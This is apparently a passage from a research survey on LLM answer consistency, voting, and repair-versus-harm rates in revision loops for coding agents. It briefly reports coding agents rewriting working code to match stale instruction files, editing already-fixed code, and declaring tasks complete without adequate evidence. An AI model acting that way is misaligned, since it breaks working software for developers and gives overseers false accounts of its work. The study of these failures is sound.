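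On GPQA Diamond, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini's answers were less consistent, but its majority answers were about as accurate as gpt-4.1's. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy for every model on both benchmarks, but the relationship was weak.

On 28% of the questions, everyone who asked gpt-4.1 got a confident wrong answer, even though they had written their own prompts. Bad luck in sampling can't account for this. The true share of errors that persist across prompts is uncertain, because typically only two or three people shared a question and a few of the answer keys appear to be wrong.

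Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of questions, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. Both models avoided option D, whatever it contained. A program can correct this kind of error by shuffling the options or rewording the question between attempts, so that a preference for a letter is no longer mistaken for a preference for an answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording prompts for the same reason, but rewording won't help if the model's scientific knowledge is wrong.

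The main experiment used models from 2025 that don't reason at length before answering, and newer ones may do better. In a smaller test with ten attempts at each of 48 questions, high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Even 20% is too high for a user who wants to accept such answers unchecked. Agreement is more useful for saving money, since Ding calculates that stopping once a consensus had formed would have cut the number of attempts by 60% without raising the error rate.

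### Asking different models

Different models make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much polling several models can correct the errors that one model repeats. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of about 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Each of those questions had nine wrong options, yet all 37 models chose the same one on one question, and 36 of them did on six others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

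The pattern continues in newer models, though the evidence is thinner. In Ding's test, gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on fourteen questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Based on their general preferences among the options, about five matches would be expected.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures a different limit, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Voting can't succeed on these questions because no model has proposed the right answer. Across 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest of mid-2026, the share was 5.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%, so pairwise correlations understate how often all the models fail together. However, the 5.2% represents just 17 problems, and the true share could plausibly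 be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On programming problems, the share was 7.9%.

This ceiling would also apply to a perfect checker choosing among the same answers, so it comes from coverage rather than voting. Voting can also fail when one of the models finds the correct answer, because models that share an error can outvote it.

Yet agreement between different models can be a better guide to correctness than agreement among one model's answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took twelve answers per problem from one strong model, Qwen3-235B, and compared ways of choosing among them. Consensus across different models beat both a majority vote and a single model acting as judge on every benchmark that still left room for improvement. On the 2024 AIME, it did as well as an oracle choosing from the same answers. The paper attributes the advantage to different models making less correlated errors.

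These findings are compatible because models from different developers share some errors but not all, and a mixed panel gains on the questions where they differ. Chen likewise found that a diverse group beat a uniform one of similar quality, but that combining models rarely beat the single best model without a good way to tell which to trust on each question. The correlation between models' errors is not enough to determine how much diversity helps. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models assess the same claims. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

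### Voting on programs

Correct programs seldom match line by line, so a vote on the text of the code would nearly always be a tie. Wang and colleagues note that voting could extend to open-ended outputs if there were a good way to tell whether two outputs agree.

The usual solution is to vote on what the programs do. A system runs all the candidates on the same inputs and groups those that behave alike. This doesn't require the correct outputs, which are the hard part of writing a test. The inputs are easy to get, since a model can write them. The system in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gets them by fuzzing, which automatically generates many varied inputs to exercise as much of a program's behaviour as possible.

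*Semantic Voting* (2026) describes a strict test of agreement between programs. The system runs each program on every input and records its result, the type of error it raised, or the fact that it ran for more than five seconds. Two programs belong to the same group only if these records match on every input. The system gives priority to groups whose programs ran without errors on all inputs. If there are none, it takes the largest group.

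*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) points out that exact matching can go wrong when correct programs differ on unusual inputs. For example, five programs might be written to average a list of numbers. Three are right for ordinary lists, but given an empty list, one returns 0, another returns nothing and the third raises an error. The other two share a bug that rounds every average down. Exact matching puts the three correct programs in separate groups and the two faulty ones together, so the vote selects a faulty program.

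*Majority Voting for Code Generation* instead compares the programs' outputs input by input and selects the program that agrees most often with the others. In the example, each good program agrees with two others on every ordinary list, while each faulty one fully agrees with only one, so a good program wins. With 32 attempts per problem, this method raised a small Qwen model's accuracy above 40%, whereas an earlier voting method had barely improved on the baseline. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* also tolerates small differences, because it measures how much the programs' behaviours differ and groups similar ones.

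Running the code provides information that counting doesn't, since a crash or an endless loop often indicates a bug. But the choice among programs that run normally is still a vote, and it succeeds only if correct behaviour is more common than any particular kind of wrong behaviour. The vote can fail when many attempts misunderstand the task in the same way. If a user wants a list without duplicates in its original order, and most attempts return it in alphabetical order, those programs will agree with one another and win the vote, however many inputs the system tries.

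## Revision as a chain of gains and losses

Voting keeps every answer, but a revision replaces the current one, so it can lose a correct answer. Gao and colleagues therefore argue in *Looping Is Not Reliability* that repeated revision alone can't make a result dependable.

Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how often revisions repair wrong answers, how often they break right ones, and how many of the current answers are right. For gains to accumulate, later revisions must not undo them. The program that runs the model can prevent this by testing each new version, storing the last good one, and deciding when to stop.

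Gao and colleagues summarize this as "depth samples transitions; orchestration determines whether value accumulates". Depth is the number of revisions, a transition is a change from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and orchestration is what the surrounding program does.

### One revision

Let *q* be the accuracy, meaning the probability that the current answer is correct. The repair rate α is the probability that a revision turns a wrong answer into a correct one. The harm rate β, which Gao and colleagues call continuation harm, is the probability that a revision turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Both rates depend on the model, the problems and the feedback it receives.

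After one revision, the correct answers consist of those that were right and survived, *q*(1 − β), and those that were wrong and got repaired, (1 − *q*)α. Subtracting *q* from the total gives the change in accuracy:

change = (1 − *q*)α − *q*β

The change is zero at the break-even accuracy

*q*\* = α/(α + β)

Another revision raises expected accuracy if current accuracy is below this level and lowers it if current accuracy is above. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the break-even accuracy is 0.75. A revision with these rates is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a right one. But once more than three-quarters of the answers are right, there are more than three times as many right answers to break as wrong ones to repair, so the revision lowers accuracy on average.

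Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, applies the equation to any step that a system performs on an existing set of answers, not only revision, and points out that it is exact when the same problems are scored before and after the step. In one experiment, the small model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after being shown a worked solution to each from another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. The repair rate of 40% was higher than the harm rate of 27%, but accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

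Revision gets harder to justify as the starting accuracy, *q*, rises. It breaks even when the repair rate is *q*/(1 − *q*) times the harm rate. Reitich calculates this ratio as 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, revisions that spoil more than one in 19 correct answers lower accuracy even if they repair every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) derives the same equation and notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

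### Many revisions

If α and β stay the same from one revision to the next, the equation also gives the accuracy after any number of revisions. Each revision multiplies the distance between the current accuracy and the break-even accuracy by 1 − α − β, so after *t* revisions

*q*ₜ = *q*\* + (*q*₀ − *q*\*)(1 − α − β)ᵗ

where *q*₀ is the starting accuracy. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, each revision removes 40% of the remaining distance to 75%, from whichever side the chain starts.

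By contrast, the ever-correct rate, the share of runs in which at least one version was correct, never falls with more revisions. A run has no correct version only if the first answer is wrong and every revision fails to repair it, so the rate after *t* revisions is 1 − (1 − *q*₀)(1 − α)ᵗ.

| Revisions | Starting at 50%: correct now | Starting at 50%: ever correct | Starting at 90%: correct now | Starting at 90%: ever correct |
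|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 60% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| 2 | 66% | 76% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 70% | 83% | 78% | 97% |
| 5 | 73% | 92% | 76% | 98% |
| 10 | 75% | 99% | 75% | over 99% |

When initial accuracy is 50%, five revisions raise the ever-correct rate to 92% and current accuracy to 73%. The gap consists of runs that reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. A perfect checker would close this gap by stopping each run at its first correct version. When initial accuracy is 90%, current accuracy falls to 76% over five revisions while the ever-correct rate rises to 98%, so a developer who tracked only the ever-correct rate would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues observed this divergence in code repair.

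Accuracy eventually settles at 75%, but individual answers keep changing. Each further revision repairs 7.5% of all answers and breaks another 7.5%, so which answers are right at the end depends partly on when the loop stops.

The starting accuracy also stops mattering after enough rounds of revision. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-8B-Instruct sets of first answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct and had it revise them repeatedly. Accuracy converged to the same value each time, so revision improved the poor sets but introduced errors into the perfect one.

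### Revising only after a rejection

So far, the loop has revised every answer. Suppose instead that a checker examines the current answer and the model revises it only if the checker rejects it. Let *a* be the checker's false acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and *r* its false rejection rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. A repair now requires the checker to reject a wrong answer and the revision to fix it, while harm requires the checker to reject a correct answer and the revision to break it. The change in accuracy becomes

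(1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)α − *qr*β

At break-even, the odds of being correct, *q*/(1 − *q*), equal α/β multiplied by (1 − *a*)/*r*. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers (*a* = 0.2) and rejects 5% of correct ones (*r* = 0.05), the multiplier is 0.8/0.05 = 16, which raises the break-even odds from 3 to 48 and the break-even accuracy from 0.75 to 0.98. The model is no better at revising than before, but the checker prevents most correct answers from being revised.

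*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reaches the same condition from the design of a commercial business-analysis agent. A checked loop helps only if it catches and fixes more errors than it introduces by wrongly flagging and changing correct steps. In the formula, halving *r* has the same effect on the break-even odds as doubling the share of wrong answers that the checker catches. A checker that rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a multiplier of 1 and gives no protection.

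*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the checker's verdict as evidence about a single answer, which leads to the same decisions. The verdict changes the estimate of *q*, while the break-even accuracy stays at α/(α + β). With the same checker and a starting accuracy of 90%, an answer that the checker rejects has only a 36% chance of being correct. This is below the break-even accuracy of 75%, so revising the answer is worthwhile. An answer that the checker accepts has a 98% chance of being correct, so the loop should leave it alone.

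A loop that stops at the first acceptance can end well below its break-even accuracy of 0.98, because every wrong answer the checker accepts becomes final. With these rates, and assuming that the checker's errors on successive versions are independent, a loop that starts at 50% accuracy ends at 77%, even with unlimited revisions. Only a low false acceptance rate keeps wrong answers from becoming final, since a low false rejection rate just protects correct ones.

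The same formula shows where any advantage of unaided revision comes from. In a simple case, a model either keeps its current answer or starts again, and a fresh attempt succeeds half the time. If the model discards right and wrong answers equally often, the break-even accuracy is 50%, so any number of revisions gives the same accuracy as a single attempt. If it discards 60% of wrong answers but only 20% of right ones, the break-even odds of a correct answer triple and the break-even accuracy rises to 75%. These figures correspond to α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the rates in the table. The whole gain here comes from the model checking its answer as it revises. Real revisions can also gain by building on the sound parts of a draft, which requires less judgement about whether the whole answer is right.

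### Do the rates stay fixed?

The equation for one revision needs no assumption about later ones, but the closed form assumes that both rates stay constant from round to round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight models and eight sets of questions, prompting each revision by just asking the question again. They estimated the starting accuracy and both rates from a single round of revision, used them to predict an accuracy curve, and compared it with the measured accuracy over five rounds. The curves matched closely, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, both rates remained nearly constant across rounds.

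*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-state model, a Markov chain in which the next state depends only on the present one. It compares the accuracy limit the chain predicts with the accuracy DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached on five mathematics benchmarks. The average error was 2.88 percentage points. The error was at most 0.1 points on three benchmarks, so it must have averaged about seven points on the other two.

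This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if the rates came from the same long runs as the final accuracy, as the paper's description of the limit suggests. A problem can't go from wrong to right twice without going back in between, so the numbers of repairs and losses are nearly equal over a long run. When they are equal, α/(α + β) must equal the average accuracy over the run, whether or not the rates were constant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues avoided this weakness by using one round to forecast the next four.

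Wu and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-3B repeatedly revised its solutions to grade-school problems, its repair rate fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, while the harm rate stayed low. With the first-round rates, the closed form predicts that accuracy should rise from 74% to about 94% after five revisions, but it rose only to 87.5%.

In a stress test, they secretly altered numbers or conditions in the reviser's copy of each problem. The same model then corrected 32% of wrong answers in the first round and broke 79% of right ones, which lowered the break-even accuracy from 95% to 29%. After five revisions, accuracy fell from 70% to 12%, well below the 29% where it would have levelled off if the rates had stayed constant. Because the problems were altered, the harm rate doesn't represent ordinary use, but the experiment shows that α and β depend on the whole set-up,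 not just the model.

If the rates are constant and add up to less than one, accuracy moves steadily towards the break-even level and can't rise and then fall. Wu and colleagues produced a rise and fall by changing the conditions midway. They cut the first drafts short, so that early revisions could complete them, and started altering the problems in round three. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% after two revisions, then dropped to 12% by the sixth. Rates measured in the first round can't predict such a reversal. Something similar could happen to an agent whose instructions or context deteriorate during a long task, though probably less abruptly.

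### Easy and hard problems

The repair rate can fall without the model getting worse at revising. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model fixes the easy errors first, so the remaining ones are harder. A mix of easy and hard problems produces this decline even when the rates for each problem are constant.

Suppose half the problems are easy, with α = 0.55 and β = 0.05, and half are hard, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.15. Both halves start at 50% accuracy. In the first round, α averages 0.3 and β averages 0.1, as in the table above, and overall accuracy rises to the same 60%. But accuracy approaches 92% on the easy half and 25% on the hard half, so overall accuracy levels off at 58% instead of 75%. After five revisions, overall accuracy is 62%, and the repair rate among the remaining wrong answers has dropped from 30% to 11%.

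The average also hides that revision is harmful on the hard half from the start. A loop that could distinguish easy problems from hard ones would revise only the easy ones, but distinguishing them is difficult in practice. *MarkovScale* tried to predict separate repair and harm rates for each question, found the predictions too unstable, and used averages over each dataset instead.

Average rates can predict accuracy poorly when the mix of problems changes. Reitich measured the two rates on arithmetic expressions nested to five different depths, then predicted accuracy on new expressions. When the new expressions had the same mix of depths, predictions from the average rates were off by 0.8 percentage points. When all the expressions in a test had the same depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth reduced it to 3.8 points. A team that measures its agent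 on routine bugs and then gives it unusual ones should expect similarly larger prediction errors.

Difficulty also complicates comparisons between models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classified the mistakes of several models and found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% for the stronger DeepSeek model. GPT-3.5's correction rate rose to 68% over three rounds of revision, while DeepSeek's stopped rising at 20% after one. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as setting up a problem wrongly, which revision seldom fixes. If that holds generally, better models have fewer wrong answers to repair, and those answers are harder to repair. They can still gain from revising if they also leave correct answers alone more reliably. Gao and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on single functions, and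 they say their experiments don't establish the rates for frontier models.

### Memory and partial progress

The two-state model treats every wrong answer alike, regardless of what happened earlier in the run. Yang, Zhang and colleagues came close to meeting this assumption by including only the latest answer in their prompts. A coding agent may also see old versions of its code and earlier test results. This history can help it avoid approaches that have already failed, but it can also cause errors. Gao and colleagues saw models reintroduce a bug they had already fixed because they were using a test report from an earlier version of the program.

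Knowing only whether an answer is right can still be enough to predict the outcome of a short chain. Reitich examined one in which Mistral answered a problem, answered again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 then kept or replaced that second answer. On average, combining the rates for the two steps gave results close to those measured across the whole chain. However, a coding agent may take dozens of steps, and the errors could build up.

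Scoring every answer as either right or wrong can also make revision look less useful than it is. Suppose a program has four bugs and each revision fixes one. Only the fourth revision counts as a repair, so a developer who estimated α from the first three would get zero and stop one revision before the program worked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a two-state model can't describe partial correctness or long tasks with intermediate goals, and that a single break-even threshold may not exist in those cases.

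This is a limitation for large programming tasks, where progress is usually piecemeal, so a few early revisions are a poor basis for estimating the value of a long loop. But more revisions aren't always better, because the final version may be worse than one from the middle of the run.

### When revision pays without a checker

Gao and colleagues criticise agents that keep revising unconditionally or declare a task complete without adequate evidence, but they accept loops whose expected repairs exceed the expected harm. This concession is substantial, because in the table a model that starts at 50% gains 23 percentage points from five revisions without a checker. That is a large improvement over submitting the first draft, and it requires five more calls to the model.

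However, users can predict this gain only if they know that accuracy is below the break-even level, and they can't tell that from the answers alone. A model that starts at 90% with the same rates also produces a series of revised answers, but its accuracy falls.

Estimating the rates requires checking answers to the same problems before and after revision and recording which ones changed. Reitich illustrates this with an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4's score on 200 grade-school problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of revision without outside feedback. The totals are consistent with eight losses and no repairs, but also with 17 losses and nine repairs, so the repair rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

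Estimating α and β can take little checking. Wu and colleagues used at most 300 pairs of answers for each set-up, scored before and after a revision. A developer could do this once and then let the model revise thousands of other answers unchecked, for as long as the estimates indicate a gain. Iteration would then replace the checking of individual answers, but it would still rely on the earlier checking of a sample, and the new problems would have to be similar enough to that sample for the same rates to apply.

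## Measured repair and harm in code

Code is well suited to measuring α and β because researchers can save every version a model writes and run each one against tests the model never saw. Several groups did this in 2026, and their counts imply break-even accuracies from about 1% to 100%. The same small model produced both extremes.

### Three forced revisions

Gao and colleagues started with 30 faulty Python functions from HumanEval, a public set of short programming exercises. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, revised each function three times, even if an earlier revision had already fixed it. In most runs, the model received feedback from a few visible tests before each revision. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed the visible tests and two further sets that the model never saw. They ran each function five times with each of six kinds of feedback,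 for a total of 900 runs.

The most detailed feedback was a current trace, which gives the number of tests the latest version passed and up to three of its failures. The table shows accuracy with this and three other kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trace | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Current trace (ever correct) | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |
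| Current result, pass or fail only | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Trace from the previous version | 68.7% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| None | 68.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

With current traces, 16% of runs produced a correct program at some point but ended with an incorrect one. Accuracy with the other kinds of feedback was lower after one revision but then stayed roughly flat. By the third revision, current traces had no clear advantage over no feedback.

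Every run started from a faulty program, so these percentages are enough to calculate the repair and harm rates for the second revision. Of the 150 runs with current traces, 123 had a correct program after one revision and 27 did not. After the second revision, the number of runs that had been correct at any point rose to 127, so that revision repaired 4 of the 27 wrong programs. But only 101 programs were correct at that point, so it also broke 26 of the 123 correct ones. The repair rate therefore fell from 82% in the first revision to 15% in the second, and the second revision's harm rate was 21%. Those second-revision rates give a break-even accuracy of 41%, and the runs had already reached 82%, so a developer would have done better to stop after one revision.

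The falling repair rate is consistent with a mix of easy and hard faults. The harm rate is harder to interpret because repeats of the same task tend to fail in the same way, so the 26 broken programs may come from only a few tasks.

### Starting from identical programs

A comparison of harm rates between different kinds of feedback within these runs would be biased. If detailed feedback helps the model solve difficult tasks it would otherwise fail, and solutions to difficult tasks are easier to break, then the runs with detailed feedback would contain more fragile programs. They would show more harm even if the feedback never made any particular program more likely to break.

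Gao and colleagues removed this bias by fixing the starting points. For 27 of the 30 tasks, they had one wrong and one correct program from the earlier work. They gave the model the same programs with each kind of feedback, asked for a single revision, and repeated this five times. They then did the same with Qwen2.5-14B, a larger version of the model, for a total of 2,430 revisions. One condition replaced the test report with neutral text of the same length, to separate the effect of the information from the effect of a longer prompt. Another paired the correct program with an outdated trace that described the wrong one.

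Each count in the table is out of 135. The last column applies the formula α/(α + β) to the 14B model's results.

| Feedback | 7B: wrong programs repaired | 7B: correct programs broken | 14B: wrong programs repaired | 14B: correct programs broken | 14B: break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 0 | 126 | 10 | 93% |
| Pass or fail only | 105 | 0 | 115 | 4 | 97% |
| Current trace | 113 | 5 | 120 | 4 | 97% |
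| Neutral text | 105 | 2 | 119 | 17 | 88% |
| Outdated trace | not tested | 12 | not tested | 34 | unknown |

These results strongly favour revision, even without a checker. With no feedback, the 14B model repaired 93% of wrong programs and broke 7% of correct ones.

Test results made little difference to the 14B model's repairs. It fixed six fewer programs with a current trace than with nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. The 7B model repaired more programs with a trace than without one. All five programs that it broke with current traces came from one exercise, where it replied that it was done and supplied no code. Gao and colleagues counted this as a failure, but the model had not introduced a bug.

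With the same kind of feedback, the same 7B model broke 21% of correct programs in the second round of forced revisions but only 4% in the frozen experiment. One possible reason is that the frozen experiment's prompt explicitly allowed the model to return the program unchanged. The frozen experiment also used one correct version per task, whereas the forced runs produced many different correct versions, some of which may have been easier to break.

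### Outdated feedback

The outdated trace did by far the most damage. The 14B model broke 34 of 135 correct programs with it, compared with 4 when the trace was current. Gao and colleagues didn't test outdated traces on wrong programs, so the repair rate α is unknown. Even if the model repaired every wrong program, the break-even accuracy would be only 80%.

The clearest example is an exercise that asks for a cipher that moves each letter four places along the alphabet, so that "hi" becomes "lm". The faulty version moved letters twelve places, which turns "hi" into "tu". Gao and colleagues gave the 7B model a corrected version together with the test report from the faulty one. In all five repeats, the model changed the shift from 4 back to 12. The report listed the correct inputs and expected outputs, and its only error was to present the faulty version's failures as the current program's.

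Different models failed on different exercises. The 14B model never broke the cipher exercise, but it broke two others in all five repeats. Its 34 failures were spread over 12 tasks, while 10 of the 7B model's 12 failures came from the cipher exercise and one other.

When researchers make many comparisons, some can look significant by chance. Gao and colleagues planned six comparisons for each of the two models and applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Only one of the twelve remained significant, the 14B model's difference of 22.2 percentage points between outdated and current traces (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 37.0, corrected *p* = 0.034). None of the 7B model's comparisons was close to significant.

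The study did not establish that outdated traces do more harm than neutral text, so it's unclear how much of the harm came from the false information. The 14B model broke 17 programs after reading neutral text. It changed the code in 78% of cases with neutral text, 82% with an outdated trace, and 47% with a current one. A current trace for a correct program shows that the visible tests passed, and part of its benefit may be that it gives the model a reason to leave the code alone.

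Gao and colleagues supplied the outdated reports deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Coding agents also encounter other kinds of outdated information. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose AGENTS.md file, where developers leave instructions for agents, no longer matched the code. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Anthropic's Claude Code never rewrote existing code, and adding one sentence of guidance stopped Codex CLI from doing so. These failures are partly a matter of interpretation, since an agent that finds a conflict can't always know whether the instructions or the code are out of date.

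Outdated bug reports can also prompt needless edits. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested agents on 200 reports of real bugs in Python projects whose fixes were already in the code. Five models changed the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases. An unnecessary edit may not break anything, so these figures are upper limits on the harm rate.

The wording of the task strongly affected how often the models edited code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited code that was already fixed 35% of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini did so about 40% of the time. When Gloaguen and colleagues told the models to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if it was absent, these shares fell to 19.5% and 11.5%, respectively. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug, without saying that it could leave the code alone, made it edit more often than before. But on 150 tasks where the existing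 fix was wrong or incomplete, permission to leave the code alone raised the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 mini wrongly did so from 77% to 94%. An instruction that lowers β can therefore lower α as well.

A model may follow bad information even when it can recognise that the information is bad. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models faulty Python programs and a plausible but wrong diagnosis of the bug. When asked separately, the models usually identified the diagnosis as wrong, yet they produced more errors when it was included in the repair task. The three open models did worse with it than with no diagnosis. GPT-5.3 Codex was misled least. Most of these tests used little or no reasoning, but in a smaller trial more reasoning did not improve the repairs.

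### Revising without knowing the task

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied a much harsher setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeatedly looked for bugs in C++ programs that people had submitted for 20 competitive programming problems. There were 40 programs per problem, some correct and some not. The prompt contained the current program and a note that it might or might not have bugs, but no problem description, test results or earlier versions.

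The models edited the programs in one of two ways. In whole-file editing, the model returned the entire corrected program. In patching, it named the single most important bug and gave the lines to replace, or answered that there were no bugs. The table shows results at temperature 0, where the loop stopped once it repeated an earlier version. The break-even accuracies were calculated from the published rates.

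| Model and method | Starting programs | α | β | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, patches | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| Gemini, patches | Wrong | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini, whole file | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Gemini, whole file | Wrong | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Qwen, patches | Correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
| Qwen, patches | Wrong | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
| Qwen, whole file | Correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
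| Qwen, whole file | Wrong | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

When Gemini patched initially correct programs, the break-even accuracy was 17%, compared with 93% for the 14B model without feedback in the frozen experiment.

The rates cover every step of a run, so even runs that start from a correct program have a repair rate, because the model can break the program and later restore it. For patches, α is higher in these runs than in runs that start from a wrong program, so the models reversed their own damage more readily than they repaired a person's mistake. Taking α from the wrong starting programs and β from the correct ones would match the frozen experiment more closely. For Gemini, this gives a break-even accuracy of 7% with patches and 38% with whole-file edits.

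Wang-Lin and colleagues also ran loops of up to 100 revisions at a temperature of 0.7. In runs that started from correct programs, Gemini's patches still broke 21.6% of correct versions at each step and repaired only 2.0% of wrong ones. With whole-file edits, both rates fell below 2%. If a program settles into a form that the model no longer changes, every later step counts as neither repair nor harm and pulls both averages towards zero, so the lower rates probably don't reflect more careful editing.

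### Endless edits

At temperature 0, the model always makes the same edit to the same program, so a loop that returns to an earlier version will repeat forever. The loop sometimes settled on a single version and sometimes cycled between several.

In one two-step cycle, Gemini was patching a line that multiplied by the length of a domain name, calculated as *l* − *k* + 1. It wrote that the length should be *l* − *k* + 1, as the code already had it, but deleted the + 1. On the next turn, it criticised *l* − *k* + 1, which was no longer in the code, and put the + 1 back.

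Some cycles contained both correct and incorrect versions. A user who stopped such a loop after an even number of steps might get a working program, while one more step would give a broken one. Because the loop repeats the same versions, further revisions make no progress.

Patches led to more and longer cycles than whole-file edits, and runs with patches took longer to settle. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole file lets the model keep the logic consistent, whereas a patch in one place may require a matching change elsewhere. They also suspect that a model often has one preferred way to write a given program. With whole-file editing it can write that version, but with patches it has to work on someone else's version and may mistake an unfamiliar approach for an error.

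The patching prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning first, which could have caused the difference. When Wang-Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same reasoning step added to whole-file editing, they still attributed the longer runs and the cycling to patches. This doesn't show that patches are a bad format for coding agents in general, because an agent that knows the task and can run tests has other ways to notice that a small change has broken something.

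Another experiment shows that repair and harm can be closely linked. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that was stronger when the model judged a program buggy. Suppressing this pattern stopped all edits, which preserved every correct program but repaired none of the wrong ones.

### Why the rates differ so much

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap in results. In the frozen experiment without feedback, it repaired 72% of wrong programs and broke none of the correct ones. In the blind study, even with whole-file edits, it repaired 1.9% of wrong versions in runs that began with a wrong program and broke 9.9% of correct versions in runs that began with a correct one.

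The most important difference is probably whether the model could tell what the program was for. A HumanEval exercise describes what the function should do, so a model can compare the code with its purpose even without test results. In the blind study, the model had to guess the purpose from the code. Someone shown only a cipher program that shifts letters by twelve places would have no reason to think twelve was wrong, and might well "correct" something else.

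The starting programs in the frozen experiment also favoured high repair rates. Gao and colleagues could only use tasks for which they had a correct version, and those versions came from the 7B model's own revisions, so this model was known to be able to solve those tasks. The blind study instead used randomly selected contest submissions. Many of the wrong ones may have needed a different algorithm, which a model can't supply without knowing the problem. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen its solutions in training.

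Finally, the frozen experiment measured one revision from a fresh start, whereas the blind study averaged over whole runs, including repeated failures on the same program. Gao and colleagues' forced revisions show how much this difference can matter, since α fell from 82% to 15% in a single round.

Most developers give an agent at least a description of the task, so the blind study is a poor guide to ordinary use. It is more relevant to automated code review, where a model may receive a file with little explanation, and to systems where agents pass code to one another. The frozen experiment makes repair look easier than it is in practice, because its bugs were selected for being fixable. A developer deciding whether to allow another revision couldn't safely use the break-even accuracy from either study.

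### Recovery depends on the task

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined GPT-4 and two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model wrote five programs per task, and the failing ones went through repeated rounds of criticism and revision.

A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the other initial programs for the same task had already passed. Recovery correlated much more strongly with the model's initial success on the task (0.71) than with the share of tests that the failing program passed at the start (0.31).

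This pattern weakens the case that revision extends what a model can do. If revision mainly fixes programs on tasks where another attempt has already succeeded, a developer with a test suite could often get the same result by sampling again. The pattern is a correlation, though, and doesn't rule out that revision solves some tasks that fresh attempts would not.

The first revision accounted for 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed. Among programs that never recovered, about 38% remained the same wrong program for all ten revisions. Showing the model the full history of its revisions raised that figure to about 49% and did not increase the recovery rate. On the hardest set of problems, it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points.

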